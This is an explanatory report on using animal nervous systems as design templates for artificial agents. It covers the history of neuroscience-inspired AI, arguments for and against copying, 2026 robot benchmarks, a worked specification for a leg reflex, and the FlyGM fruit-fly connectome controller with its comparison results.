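# Using nervous systems as design templates for artificial agents

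## What engineers borrow from nervous systems

Some researchers build artificial agents by copying features of animal nervous systems, such as a wiring diagram, a way of signalling, a learning rule or a set of innate drives. This work is part of NeuroAI, which *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) defines as research that uses ideas from brains to improve AI and uses AI to study brains. Agent builders mostly care about improving AI, so they need to know which features to copy and whether copying them makes an agent better than an ordinary one.

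### Neurons, synapses and brain regions

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and passes signals on. Its inputs arrive mostly on branches called dendrites, where they shift the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief all-or-nothing electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre, the axon. The junction where an axon meets another cell is a synapse. At most synapses the spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which pushes the receiving cell's voltage towards the threshold (excitation) or keeps it from getting there (inhibition). A typical neuron receives many inputs of both kinds at once, and it fires when excitation exceeds inhibition by enough to reach the threshold.

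Plasticity is the ability of a synapse to change strength with activity or experience. Some synapses change within seconds, while others need minutes of sustained activity or hours for the cell to make proteins. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, noradrenaline and acetylcholine, are chemical signals that act on many neurons at once and change how they respond or learn. Noradrenaline, for example, signals arousal and novelty, and it shifts an animal between relying on what it knows and trying something else.

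A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. The fruit fly brain's connectome has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The human brain has more than 80 billion neurons, and nobody has mapped it at that resolution.

Neuroscientists assign different jobs to different brain regions, though these short descriptions are simplifications. The cortex, the outer sheet of the mammalian brain, learns slowly from many experiences and supports perception and planning. The hippocampus stores single episodes after one or a few exposures. The basal ganglia select among competing actions. The cerebellum calibrates movements by correcting their errors. The hypothalamus regulates bodily needs such as food, water and temperature, and produces much of the urge to meet them. The brainstem controls breathing, heartbeat and many reflexes, and relays commands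 for movement.

Different brain regions can work on the same behaviour at different speeds. One reflex keeps the eyes on target while the head turns, with a delay of about 10 milliseconds, which is far too short for the cortex to take part. New glasses make this reflex inaccurate. The cerebellum then detects the image slipping across the retina and adjusts the reflex over hours or days. Afterward, the new setting moves to a brainstem nucleus that can apply it quickly.

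### Conventional networks and agents

A conventional network, in the sense used from here on, is an artificial neural network of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are inputs, the w's are weights and b is an adjustable offset. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, lists units that stand for neurons and weights that stand for synapses among the principles of deep learning that came from neuroscience. Designers arrange the units in layers, and a network with many layers is called "deep".

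Training starts from a measure of error, the loss L. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus from the output layer back to the input layer, and so works out how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

The step size η is small, and the computer repeats the update many times on small batches of examples. Developers usually freeze the weights before deploying the network.

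An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, so that its actions affect what it observes next. Its policy is the function that turns observations into actions, and a conventional network often computes it. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by reward. Nobody supplies the correct action. The agent tries things, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Many versions also learn a value V(s), a prediction of the total future reward from situation s. Temporal-difference learning corrects that prediction at every step, using the error

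δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward that just arrived, s′ is the new situation and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. A positive δ means that things went better than predicted. The same quantity turns up again below, inside a monkey's brain.

### The two kinds of system side by side

Most of the contrasts in this table come from Zador and colleagues. They want AI researchers to borrow more from brains, and they draw the contrasts sharply.

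| | Animal nervous system | Conventional network |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Specialised regions with heavy feedback; the genome lays out the overall plan before learning starts | Mostly forward, layer by layer; designers choose the architecture, and weights start out random |
| Timing | Spikes, whose millisecond timing can carry information; few cells fire at any moment | Continuous numbers, which the units compute in step with one another |
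| Learning | Continues through life, at many speeds, with neuromodulators controlling when and how much | One long training phase, then frozen weights |
| Drives | Internal states such as hunger and pain, partly innate | A loss or reward that the designers choose |
| Energy | About 20 watts for a human brain | About 50 gigawatt-hours to train a frontier language model |

Several entries in the table need qualifying. Networks with internal feedback have existed for decades, and a language model takes each word it produces as input for the next. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a longer report with the same title from the same August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) count only two timescales of learning in a language model: slow pretraining, and fast use that doesn't change the weights. In animals they count a range from seconds, for getting used to a smell or a sound, to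 millennia, for evolution. A model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour by looking up documents or rereading its own notes. Zador and colleagues regard such additions as workarounds because they make no lasting change to the model's knowledge.

The energy row is the most striking comparison and the least fair. At 20 watts, a brain would take about 285,000 years to use 50 gigawatt-hours. But the row compares the energy needed to run one brain with the energy needed to train a model that millions of people can then use. It also leaves out whatever energy went into evolving the brain's starting design.

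### Four levels of copying

The term "brain-inspired" is vague unless a builder specifies what the design copies. The usual starting point is a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr, which *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) adapts for AI researchers. Marr distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level), the procedure it uses (the algorithmic level) and the physical or software machinery that carries out the procedure (the implementation level).

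Marr's implementation level is too coarse for building agents, because a designer can take a real wiring diagram and fill it with crude units, or put realistic cells into an invented network. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, splits this level into three. Splitting it into two is enough here, which gives four levels in total: the goal a circuit serves, its algorithm, its wiring and its cell physics. A designer could copy something from a fruit fly walking towards food at each level.

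A builder who copies only the insect's goal, reaching the source of a smell, rewards an agent for arriving and leaves the method to training. To find the source, insects use the wind and compare the smell at their two antennae. According to *Third-Order Neurons in the Lateral Horn Enhance Bilateral Contrast of Odor Inputs*, bees, ants and locusts get worse at following smells when experimenters cross their antennae and fix them in place.

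The comparison between antennae is an algorithm: turn towards the side with the stronger signal. Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, tested it by making flies' smell neurons sensitive to light and then lighting one antenna at a time while the fly walked on a ball. The flies turned towards the lit antenna. The team also recorded from DNa02, a pair of neurons, one on each side of the brain, that carry steering commands down to the circuits that move the legs. Turning speed followed the difference between the two cells' firing rates in a nearly straight line:

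turning speed ≈ k × (right firing rate − left firing rate)

with k a constant. A two-wheeled robot with two chemical sensors could run that rule in a line of code. It wouldn't be the fly's whole method of turning, though. When the team silenced both DNa02 cells, the flies' turning speed did not change, so other neurons must be able to do the job.

At the wiring level, the puzzle is how the brain gets a left-right difference at all, because most of the fly's smell neurons send their axons to both sides of the brain, which should blur the difference. Tobin, Wilson and Lee (2017), in *Wiring variations that enable and constrain neural computation in a sensory microcircuit*, traced all 53 smell neurons of one type in a single fly, along with the five cells that relay their signals deeper into the brain. The relay cells received 3,504 synapses from the antenna on their own side and 2,575 from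 the opposite one, about 36% more from the near side. Further along, Rayshubskiy and colleagues found pathways in the connectome that excite DNa02 on one side while inhibiting it on the other. A design that copies wiring would keep these connections, and perhaps use the synapse counts as weights, while leaving each unit as simple as in a conventional network.

Cell physics covers what happens inside cells and at synapses. *Asymmetric neurotransmitter release enables rapid odour lateralization in Drosophila* (2012) reports that each spike in a smell neuron releases about 40% more neurotransmitter on the neuron's own side. The receiving cells on that side start firing a few milliseconds earlier than those on the other side and fire 30 to 50% faster, and a walking fly can detect a difference of only 5% in the total input from its antennae. Tobin and colleagues later traced most of the difference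 in connection strength to the number of synapses, so a copy of the wiring alone would capture much of the effect.

But synapse counts can be a poor guide to connection strength. The fly that Tobin and colleagues mapped had three relay cells on the left and two on the right, and each right-hand cell received 53% more synapses from the smell neurons. The right-hand cells also had larger dendrites, so each synapse changed their voltage less. In a detailed electrical model of the five cells, this offset the extra synapses, and a spike from a smell neuron produced almost the same average response on both sides. An engineer who used raw synapse counts as weights would make each connection on the right about 50% too strong.

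Engineers can copy a nervous system at different levels of detail, and each level has drawbacks. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), written mainly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, goes no deeper than goals and algorithms.

### Borrowings and later parallels

The first exchange between the fields was a direct borrowing in 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the neuron as a logical gate and showed that networks of such gates could compute logical functions. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt turned the model into the perceptron, a machine that learned from feedback. Early results were disappointing. As the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) recounts, interest fell further after researchers showed that a single-layer perceptron could not learn "exclusive or", the function that is true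 when exactly one of two inputs is true.

A network with more layers can learn it, if there is a way to train them. Paul Werbos in 1974 and David Rumelhart and colleagues in 1985 described such a method, called backpropagation. The method is an application of calculus, and its inventors did not find it by recording from neurons. Neuroscience contributed indirectly. Hassabis and colleagues credit a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists with first seeing what backpropagation meant for the study of intelligence.

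Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition for years, have the clearest biological origins. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex. Further work distinguished "simple" cells, which respond to a particular pattern at a particular place, from "complex" cells, which pool such responses and tolerate small shifts. Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered artificial version, the Neocognitron, in 1980. By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues were training networks of this family with backpropagation, a method that did not come from biology. A convolutional network slides the same small filter over the whole image, pools nearby responses and repeats this layer after layer. The filtering, pooling and hierarchy all came from biology.

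Reinforcement learning borrowed less directly, drawing at first on animal behaviour rather than neurons. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto showed in 1981 that temporal-difference learning could explain conditioning results that the standard psychological model could not, according to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). One such result is second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns that a bell predicts food, then that a light predicts the bell, and comes to respond to the light although food never directly followed it. The bell's learned value is the V(s′) term in the formula for δ, so the light gains value without food.

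The link to dopamine came later, by luck. Gadye (2021), in *Discovering Dopamine's Role in Reward Prediction Error*, describes how Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys to study movement. When a monkey reached for a treat in a box with a door, Schultz expected the neurons to fire as it moved, but they fired when the door sprang open. Once the monkey was used to getting the same treat each time, they stopped responding. The mathematician Peter Dayan recognised the pattern as the error δ, which falls to zero when a reward is fully predicted. Starkweather and Uchida (2020), in *Dopamine reward prediction errors*, call the correspondence exceptional. The algorithm had been developed without copying dopamine neurons, and it then helped to explain the brain. The fit is looser than it first looked, because dopamine signals differ between brain regions and some of the neurons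 respond to punishment.

Engineers continued to borrow directly from neuroscience. A DeepMind system that learned Atari games in 2015 stored past experiences and trained on them again later. Hassabis and colleagues trace this technique, called experience replay, directly to theories of how the hippocampus and cortex work together in memory. Claims about attention deserve more suspicion. Zador and colleagues say that the attention mechanism in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, draws on the way the cortex allocates its resources. Some earlier vision networks did imitate primates by looking at one part of an image after another, but a transformer compares many words at once, which resembles a moving gaze much less.

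### Emulation and living tissue

Whole-brain emulation, a separate project, aims to reproduce a particular brain closely enough that the copy behaves as the original would. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) places biophysically detailed simulation of a whole brain at Marr's implementation level, and predicts that using it for safety is many years away and would be computationally very inefficient. Zador and colleagues think a coarse model of the mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, is feasible within five years, and a functional model of the human brain in about twenty.

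Using a nervous system as a template and emulating it can involve the same data and even the same software, and a controller built from a fly's connectome is a borderline case. The two projects differ in their test of success. If deleting half the neurons and retraining the rest makes a robot walk better, an engineer using the fly as a template should do it, even though the same change would ruin an emulation of that fly.

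Some researchers compute with living neurons. They grow nerve cells on electrodes, send signals in and read activity out, so the tissue itself does the computing. The cells have their own physical properties, need feeding and eventually die. Fellous and colleagues allow that future devices may include biological materials. An agent that only uses the nervous system as a template runs in ordinary software or on a chip, where its builder can copy it, pause it and change any part.

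## Choosing a feature to copy and how closely to copy it

A nervous system has far more features than anyone could copy, and most of them would not help a robot. One way to choose is to start with something conventional networks do badly and ask how animals do it. About seventy researchers and programme managers took this approach at the workshop the NSF convened in August 2025. In the shorter of the two resulting papers, Zador and colleagues name three gaps in current AI: it copes poorly with the physical world, its learning is limited and brittle, and it wastes energy and data. They doubt that scaling up today's methods alone will close these gaps, and they match each gap to principles from neuroscience.

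### Three gaps and the biology behind them

They illustrate the first gap with an AI that passes the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. They argue that animals do better partly because their bodies and brains evolved together. A springy tendon stores energy and releases it later in the stride, which leaves the nervous system less to control. A human fingertip has roughly 240 touch receptors per square centimetre, which detect texture, pressure and slip. Most robots are stiff, and separate teams usually design the body and the controller.

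There is strong evidence that animal bodies do part of the work of control, but weaker evidence that a controller has to fit one particular body. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes tadpoles with eyes transplanted onto their tails. The optic nerves ran to the spinal cord instead of the brain, yet the tadpoles could still learn from what they saw, although evolution had not prepared them for this arrangement.

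The second principle for the physical world is that an agent should learn by predicting what its own actions will do and correcting the errors. Some cells in the retina respond most strongly when a scene violates expectations. Predictive coding extends the idea to the whole cortex, proposing that each level predicts the activity below it and passes only the errors upwards. Zador and colleagues call this framework influential but concede that the direct evidence from recordings is contested. Engineers can still train robots to predict the results of their actions, as many conventional researchers already do, but they have to justify the method by how well it works.

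The workshop's best-supported proposal for addressing brittle learning is layered control. Spinal reflexes act within milliseconds while slower regions plan, so an animal whose plan fails still has its reflexes. Roboticists have used the same idea since the 1980s. Zador and colleagues want to use control theory to guarantee safe behaviour in the lower layers and learned policies to add flexibility in the upper ones, but they consider how best to combine the two an open problem.

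They also propose separate fast and slow memories, like those of the hippocampus and cortex, under the control of neuromodulators. Decades of work support the split between the two memories. Neuromodulators give designers much less specific guidance, because neuroscientists are only beginning to understand how these chemicals interact. A designer who adds "a dopamine signal" to an agent is picking one theory of dopamine. Another proposal is to replace random starting weights with something like the wiring plan in a genome. Animals clearly benefit from such a plan, but Zador and colleagues estimate that systems that grow from genome-like rules are ten to twenty years away.

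The remedy for inefficiency is to compute only when something happens and to keep memory next to where the computation takes place. Hardly anyone disputes that brains do both, but it is less certain that machines would benefit from doing so. In the longer workshop report, Fellous and colleagues note that the most common kind of computer memory slows down when a program reads it in an unpredictable order. Updating a network synchronously, layer by layer, may therefore remain the best compromise between cost, speed and energy.

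### The case against copying

Many features of nervous systems may be ways around limits that engineers don't face. Evolution could only modify animals that already existed, and each version had to survive. It built brains from cells that carry signals slowly, and it couldn't copy what a parent had learned into its offspring's synapses, whereas a company can copy a trained network to a thousand robots in an afternoon.

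Aircraft are the usual example of a design that doesn't copy nature closely, since they fly without flapping. In a statement for Fellous and colleagues, Blake Richards, a neuroscientist at McGill University, uses the same comparison to argue that brains and AI must face common problems, such as working out which connections to change after an error, just as birds and aeroplanes both have to deal with lift and friction. Shared problems are a good reason for the two fields to read each other's papers, but not a reason to copy a particular biological feature.

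The historical argument comes from Richard Sutton, one of the researchers behind temporal-difference learning, who in 2019 called it the "bitter lesson" of AI research. An essay in the magazine Asterisk summarises it as the claim that simple, general methods with massive computation and data beat hand-crafted details, whether or not those details came from the brain. Built-in structure helps most when data are scarce and can become a restriction when they are plentiful. The essay largely agrees with Sutton about architectures and learning rules, but predicts that neuroscience will contribute more to training signals, which shape the goals a network learns.

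In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's designer recalls assuming that a robot would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence did both with vision alone, by training on more demonstrations. Touch may still help, though. Google DeepMind trained its newest robot model partly on touch data from a dataset with 5,000 hours of manipulation, according to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026).

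Researchers in the field are among its sharpest critics. Tobi Delbruck of ETH Zurich, who builds brain-like sensors, writes in the workshop report that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back", because ordinary digital chips kept improving. The participants also said that one of the field's weaknesses was having too few success stories, or too few visible ones.

Sutton's argument has limits. Convolution and experience replay both drew on neuroscience, and both worked well with more data and faster computers, so a simple borrowed idea can be a general method. The argument is also weaker for a machine whose computing power can't be increased, such as a small robot with a battery and a cheap processor. Still, given the record, a builder should expect a conventional network to outperform one with a borrowed feature unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

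### Conventional robots in late 2026

Any such reason must still hold when compared with current systems, and some of the workshop's examples quickly became outdated. Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, is a conventional model that turns images and instructions into movements. In a pilot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, it controlled humanoid robots that picked metal brackets out of bins and packed them into trays in the order each car needed. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded 96% of the time after a few weeks of additional training.

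Google DeepMind's results don't fit well with the strong version of the argument about bodies. Its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes one model for everything from pairs of arms to full humanoids, and in July Google DeepMind (2026) released a smaller model that adapts to a new body with a few hours of data. But adapting to a body is easier than using it well. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the July generation, on a humanoid with five-fingered hands, scored 92% at unscrewing a light bulb, 36% at screwing one in and 32% at a task with a dustpan.

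General-purpose language models can also control robots, but much less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine of them on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts. All nine earned full marks for finding their way around a warehouse. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that none of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and that together they put five dishes in the rack over 90 attempts. Zador and colleagues' point therefore still holds, at least for dishes.

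A separate controller kept that humanoid balanced, so the 61 successes are little evidence of whether a language model can keep a robot upright. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of the control was left to the models, using several levels that started with direct motor commands.

A second November test, Robots' Last Exam, shows how much difficulty a body adds. It has 16 complete workflows in simulated cafés, shops, laboratories and similar places. When models could move free-floating grippers and a camera at will, the best finished five workflows. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that none of the nine models finished any when they had to control a simulated robot with real joint limits. The best model did complete 46 of 80 shorter tasks that began from a prepared starting position.

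Robots are further along in walking and running than in using their hands. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a robot at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has. Even Zador and colleagues say that learned walking already transfers to natural terrain.

Artificial Analysis let each model practise a task five times and save instructions for itself. This is useful, but robots are still far from learning new work on the job as people do. Running the models can also be surprisingly expensive. In an experiment by Robocurve, Astra controlled physical robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. Processing cost $164.34 per attempt until better control software cut that to $12.72. The new software also raised the success rate from five in ten to ten in ten with the same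 model.

These demonstrations leave a lot untested. The factory robots repeated one kind of job, and a 96% success rate still means one failure in every 25 attempts. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be hard. The model runs on remote servers, which adds a delay too long for a robot to catch itself when it stumbles. Many human jobs take hours, but the most impressive demonstrations last minutes and don't show how a robot holds up after months of wear.

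Rankings also depend on which tasks the testers include. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a 42-task benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra briefly came first because enough of the tasks rewarded general knowledge, even though it was poor at the precise movements that specialised robot models handled better.

For someone choosing a template, the biggest omission in these tests is the lack of a brain-inspired system for comparison. When a conventional robot drops the laundry, that shows a problem exists, but not that copying the cerebellum would solve it.

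### Writing the specification

A builder can work through much of this on one page before building anything. Fellous and colleagues insist on a concrete hypothesis about why a brain structure would help, and warn against copying architecture for its own sake. The page should record the gap, the borrowed feature, the level of copying (goal, algorithm, wiring or cell physics), the predicted measurable gain, the matched baseline, and the result that would end the project. The last is the easiest to leave out, and it is very hard to write honestly after a year of work.

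Suppose a team has a six-legged robot the size of a shoebox and has used reinforcement learning to train a conventional policy that controls all six legs. The robot walks well in the laboratory but badly elsewhere. This problem is common. Understanding Robots describes a company whose robot could walk on almost every surface but tripped on one very rough carpet. The team sends its robot across 200 stretches of unfamiliar floor and watches the videos. The robot falls or gets stuck on 40 of the stretches, usually after a foot catches on something while swinging forward.

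Animals from insects to cats have a reflex for this. The leg pulls back, lifts higher and tries again. There is some engineering evidence as well. The biologist Hillel Chiel, in his statement for the workshop report, points to work from 1996 in which local reflexes helped a six-legged robot cross rough terrain without calculating its responses in advance. The team's page might look like this:

| Entry | What the team writes |
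|---|---|
| Gap | 40 failures in 200 crossings of unfamiliar floors, mostly from caught feet |
| Borrowed feature | The reflex that lifts a leg when it hits something in mid-swing |
| Level of copying | Algorithm: one rule, running on a small processor in each leg |
| Predicted gain | At most half as many failures as the baseline, for no more than 5% extra energy per metre |
| Matched baseline | The same body, foot sensors, training floors and total computation, but no reflex |
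| Result that ends the project | After three months, more than three-quarters as many failures as the baseline |

If the result falls between the last two thresholds, the team allows itself one redesign.

The predicted gain needs a mechanism behind it, and here it is speed. The central policy chooses new leg movements 50 times a second, so a foot may push against an obstacle for 20 milliseconds before anything changes. At a swing speed of half a metre per second it travels

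0.5 m/s × 0.020 s = 10 mm

in that time, which could be enough to wedge it under the edge of a carpet. A leg processor that checks the foot sensor 500 times a second reacts within 2 milliseconds, or 1 millimetre.

The baseline has to have the foot sensors too, because otherwise the team would credit the reflex with the benefit of touch. It also has to train on the same floors as the version with the reflex. The company with the carpet problem bought a lot of carpets, and training on more floors may be all this robot needs. Both versions should get equal hours of tuning, since Robocurve's result shows how much control software alone can change a score. The later section "Testing how its behaviour differs from that of a conventional network" covers how to run such a comparison.

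The gap entry also needs a date, because conventional robots are improving quickly. For the same reason, the team should repeat its 200 crossings with the best available policy before spending the three months.

### Copying too much and copying too little

Animals may keep reflexes like this one close to the leg because nerves are slow and sending signals to the brain takes time. In a shoebox-sized robot, a signal travels along a wire almost instantly, and the 20-millisecond delay comes entirely from how often the policy runs. The team should therefore also test a smaller central policy that runs 500 times a second and receives the same foot signals. If it does as well as the reflex, putting the rule in the leg only made up for slow nerves, which the robot doesn't have.

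It is easy to copy a detail that only helps the animal, because the detail really is useful there. The retina compresses images by orders of magnitude to send them to the brain through an optic nerve of limited size. A robot whose camera sits ten centimetres from its processor can send the whole image through a cheap cable. Compression might still save energy, but then the specification should list energy savings as the predicted benefit. Similarly, a digital chip can attach a number to each spike, which a neuron can't, and Fellous and colleagues suggest doing this. Such a design keeps the useful part of spiking, which is staying silent until there is something to send.

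The opposite error is to abstract until nothing biological remains. Prediction, for example, is also a feature of every language model, and modularity is a feature of most software. Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories complains in the workshop report that people have long been able to find some justification in the brain's complexity for their toy ideas about thinking. He recommends embracing more of that complexity, including the brain's randomness and its variety of parts, which is nearly the reverse of Delbruck's advice.

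A quick check is to cross out every biological word in the specification and see whether an engineer who had never studied animals would have written the same design. "Fast control of the legs underneath slow planning" fails because roboticists already build machines that way. The reflex does better because it specifies a trigger, a response and a condition. The leg lifts on contact during the forward swing, when contact means an obstacle, but not at the end of a step, when it means the ground. A design that fails the check may still make a good robot, but its success would not be evidence for copying nervous systems.

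## Using a mapped wiring diagram as the controller

A builder who wants to copy a nervous system's wiring can now download a map of a whole brain. The usual choice is the adult fruit fly, the only walking animal for which researchers have nearly complete maps of both the brain and the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. These maps show which neurons connect and at how many synapses, but the builder still has to decide how each neuron responds to its input, how strong each synapse is, and how the brain connects to a body.

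### What the wiring predicts without a body

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used a simple model of 127,400 fly neurons. It treats them as identical "leaky integrate-and-fire" units, which add up incoming pulses, gradually lose the total, and fire when it reaches a threshold. The strength of each connection is its synapse count times one constant, with a plus sign if the sending neuron excites and a minus sign if it inhibits. The team set that constant by hand and took the other values from earlier research, without any training.

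Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 pulses a second triggered MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, in every simulation. When the connection weights were shuffled at random, this happened in only 1 simulation out of 100. Researchers also activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and, using light, in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would trigger MN9, and 10 of them did so in the flies. Of the 95 types it predicted would not, four did. Across all 164 predictions that could be tested, the model was right 91% of the time. Most cell types have no effect on MN9, so a prediction of no effect is likely to be right. Excluding the 106-type screen, the model was right 84% of the time, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number.

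In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) kept the fly's connections between visual neurons and trained the parameters missing from the map on a motion-detection task. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that they built 50 such models, whose activity agreed almost entirely with recordings from 26 studies of living flies. The agreement is weaker for individual cells. Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier of Stanford University recorded from neurons in the same part of the brain and found that cells with similar connections did not necessarily respond alike.

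Neither of these models had to move a body.

### How FlyGM works

In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a wiring map of the fruit fly brain as the policy of a simulated fly that walks, turns and flies. Their network, the Fly-connectomic Graph Model (FlyGM), has 139,246 units, one per neuron. Of these, 19,262 are afferent (they bring signals in from the senses) and 1,488 are efferent (they carry commands out). The rest are intrinsic and connect only to other neurons. Each unit's state is a list of 32 numbers, and H is the table of all these states.

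The wiring enters as a matrix W. Its entry for the connection from neuron u to neuron v is

W_vu = (excitatory synapses from u to v) − (inhibitory synapses from u to v)

and training never changes it. At each control step the program does the following:

1. It compresses the observation. For walking, this consists of 1,253 numbers, including joint angles, touch, the path to follow and two small camera images. A trained encoder reduces them to 32.
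2. It injects those 32 numbers into the afferent neurons, through a trained gate that combines them with each neuron's current state.
3. It computes M = WH. Each neuron receives the sum of the states of the neurons that synapse onto it, weighted by signed synapse count.
4. It updates every neuron with the same small trained network f, so that the new state of neuron v is f(M_v, η_v). The descriptor η_v is a set of trained numbers that belongs to neuron v alone. It stands in for properties that the map doesn't record, such as how excitable the cell is.
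5. It passes the efferent states to a trained decoder, which produces 59 commands for the joints and the sticky feet.

A small example shows what the wiring contributes. Take a brain with a touch neuron, a middle neuron and a motor neuron, and give each a state of one number instead of 32. The touch neuron makes two excitatory synapses onto the middle neuron and four onto the motor neuron. The middle neuron makes three inhibitory synapses onto the motor neuron. With a row for each receiver and a column for each sender, in the order touch, middle, motor, the matrix is

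```
      0   0   0
W  =  2   0   0
      4  -3   0
```

Something presses on the leg, and the encoder and gate set the touch neuron to 0.5. The middle neuron has a state of 0.4 left over from the previous step, and the motor neuron is at 0. Multiplying W by these states gives 0 for the touch neuron and

middle: 2 × 0.5 = 1.0

motor: 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.8

If the shared update is f(m, η) = max(0, m + η) and the descriptors are 0, −0.4 and −0.3, the new states are 0, 0.6 and 0.5. If the decoder multiplies the motor neuron's state of 0.5 by 20, the leg joint gets a command to move 10 degrees.

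If the pressure continues for another step, the middle neuron has risen to 0.6, so the motor neuron's input falls to 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.6 = 0.2. The motor neuron's descriptor brings this below zero, and the neuron goes silent. The leg therefore pushes once and stops, even though the touch continues. If the middle neuron were excitatory instead, the first command would be 58 degrees and the next 70. A wrong sign can therefore turn a brief push into a growing one, unless training compensates for it.

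### Training by imitation, then by reward

FlyGM did not discover walking. Its simulated body, called flybody, comes with conventional controllers that can already walk and fly like recorded flies. Jin and colleagues ran these experts, kept the successful runs of more than 100 steps and trained FlyGM to copy them. For every command the expert produces a bell curve, with a mean and a spread, from which the simulator draws the actual action. The imitation loss has the form

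L = D_KL(student ‖ expert) + λ(t) × (squared error in means and log spreads)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's curves are from the expert's and is zero when they coincide. The factor λ shrinks during training, so the squared error matters most at the beginning.

The team then switched to reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation, a standard method. It limits how much any update gains from changing the probability of an action, so that one lucky run doesn't ruin a gait the network has already learned. A separate, conventional network estimates how much reward to expect.

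### How much the fly's wiring helped

The team mainly compared FlyGM with a rewired graph, in which they shuffled the connections but kept each neuron's number of inputs and outputs. They also tested a fully random graph of the same size and a multilayer perceptron (a plain layered network) with more trainable parameters than FlyGM. The table gives the angle error, the difference in degrees between the fly's orientation and its target.

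| Controller | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Turning at 4 rad/s | Turning at 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyGM with signed weights | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| FlyGM with every weight set to 1 | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Rewired graph, every weight 1 | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |
| Random graph, every weight 1 | 12.11 | 11.33 | 17.45 | 125.36 |

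The hardest turn is about 400 degrees per second, which is more than one full rotation per second. FlyGM clearly does best on it, and during imitation training reached a lower error in fewer updates than any other controller. But the gap between 8.29 and 13.55 reflects two differences, because the rewired graph lost the original synapse counts and signs as well as the original connections.

An ablation in the appendix separates the effect of the connections from that of their weights. With unit weights, FlyGM's error on the hardest turn rises to 11.00 degrees. The fly's choice of connections therefore accounts for 2.55 degrees of the 5.26-degree gap, and the weights account for the rest. On the three easier tasks the connections account for most of the gap, and in slow walking they account for all of it. So the wiring seems to help in this set-up. But the paper doesn't test a rewired graph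 with signed synapse counts, so we can't tell whether the fly's own weights are special or whether any graph would steer better with a mixture of large, small, positive and negative weights.

The paper also reports that every reduced version of FlyGM beats all the other controllers. On the hardest turn that is barely true. With unit weights and no descriptors the error is 13.23, which is hard to distinguish from 13.55 when the rewired graph's own results varied by about 0.7. (The rewired graph did have descriptors, so even a tie is to the connectome's credit.)

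Jin and colleagues also tried a spiking network, whose flies fell over immediately at this turning speed and scored 125.73. The random graph scored 125.36, so its flies probably fell too. If they did, the score doesn't measure how well they steered.

That spiking network is a poor test of spiking. It has no connectome. It is a copy of the perceptron with integrate-and-fire units in place of the continuous ones, and its first layer has only 32 units. At each step, this layer reduces 1,253 sensor readings to at most 32 yes-or-no signals. The network never learned a stable gait, and its best average reward was about 35, against 334 for FlyGM. The paper concludes that realistic single neurons can't replace realistic wiring, but the narrow input layer may explain the failure just as well.

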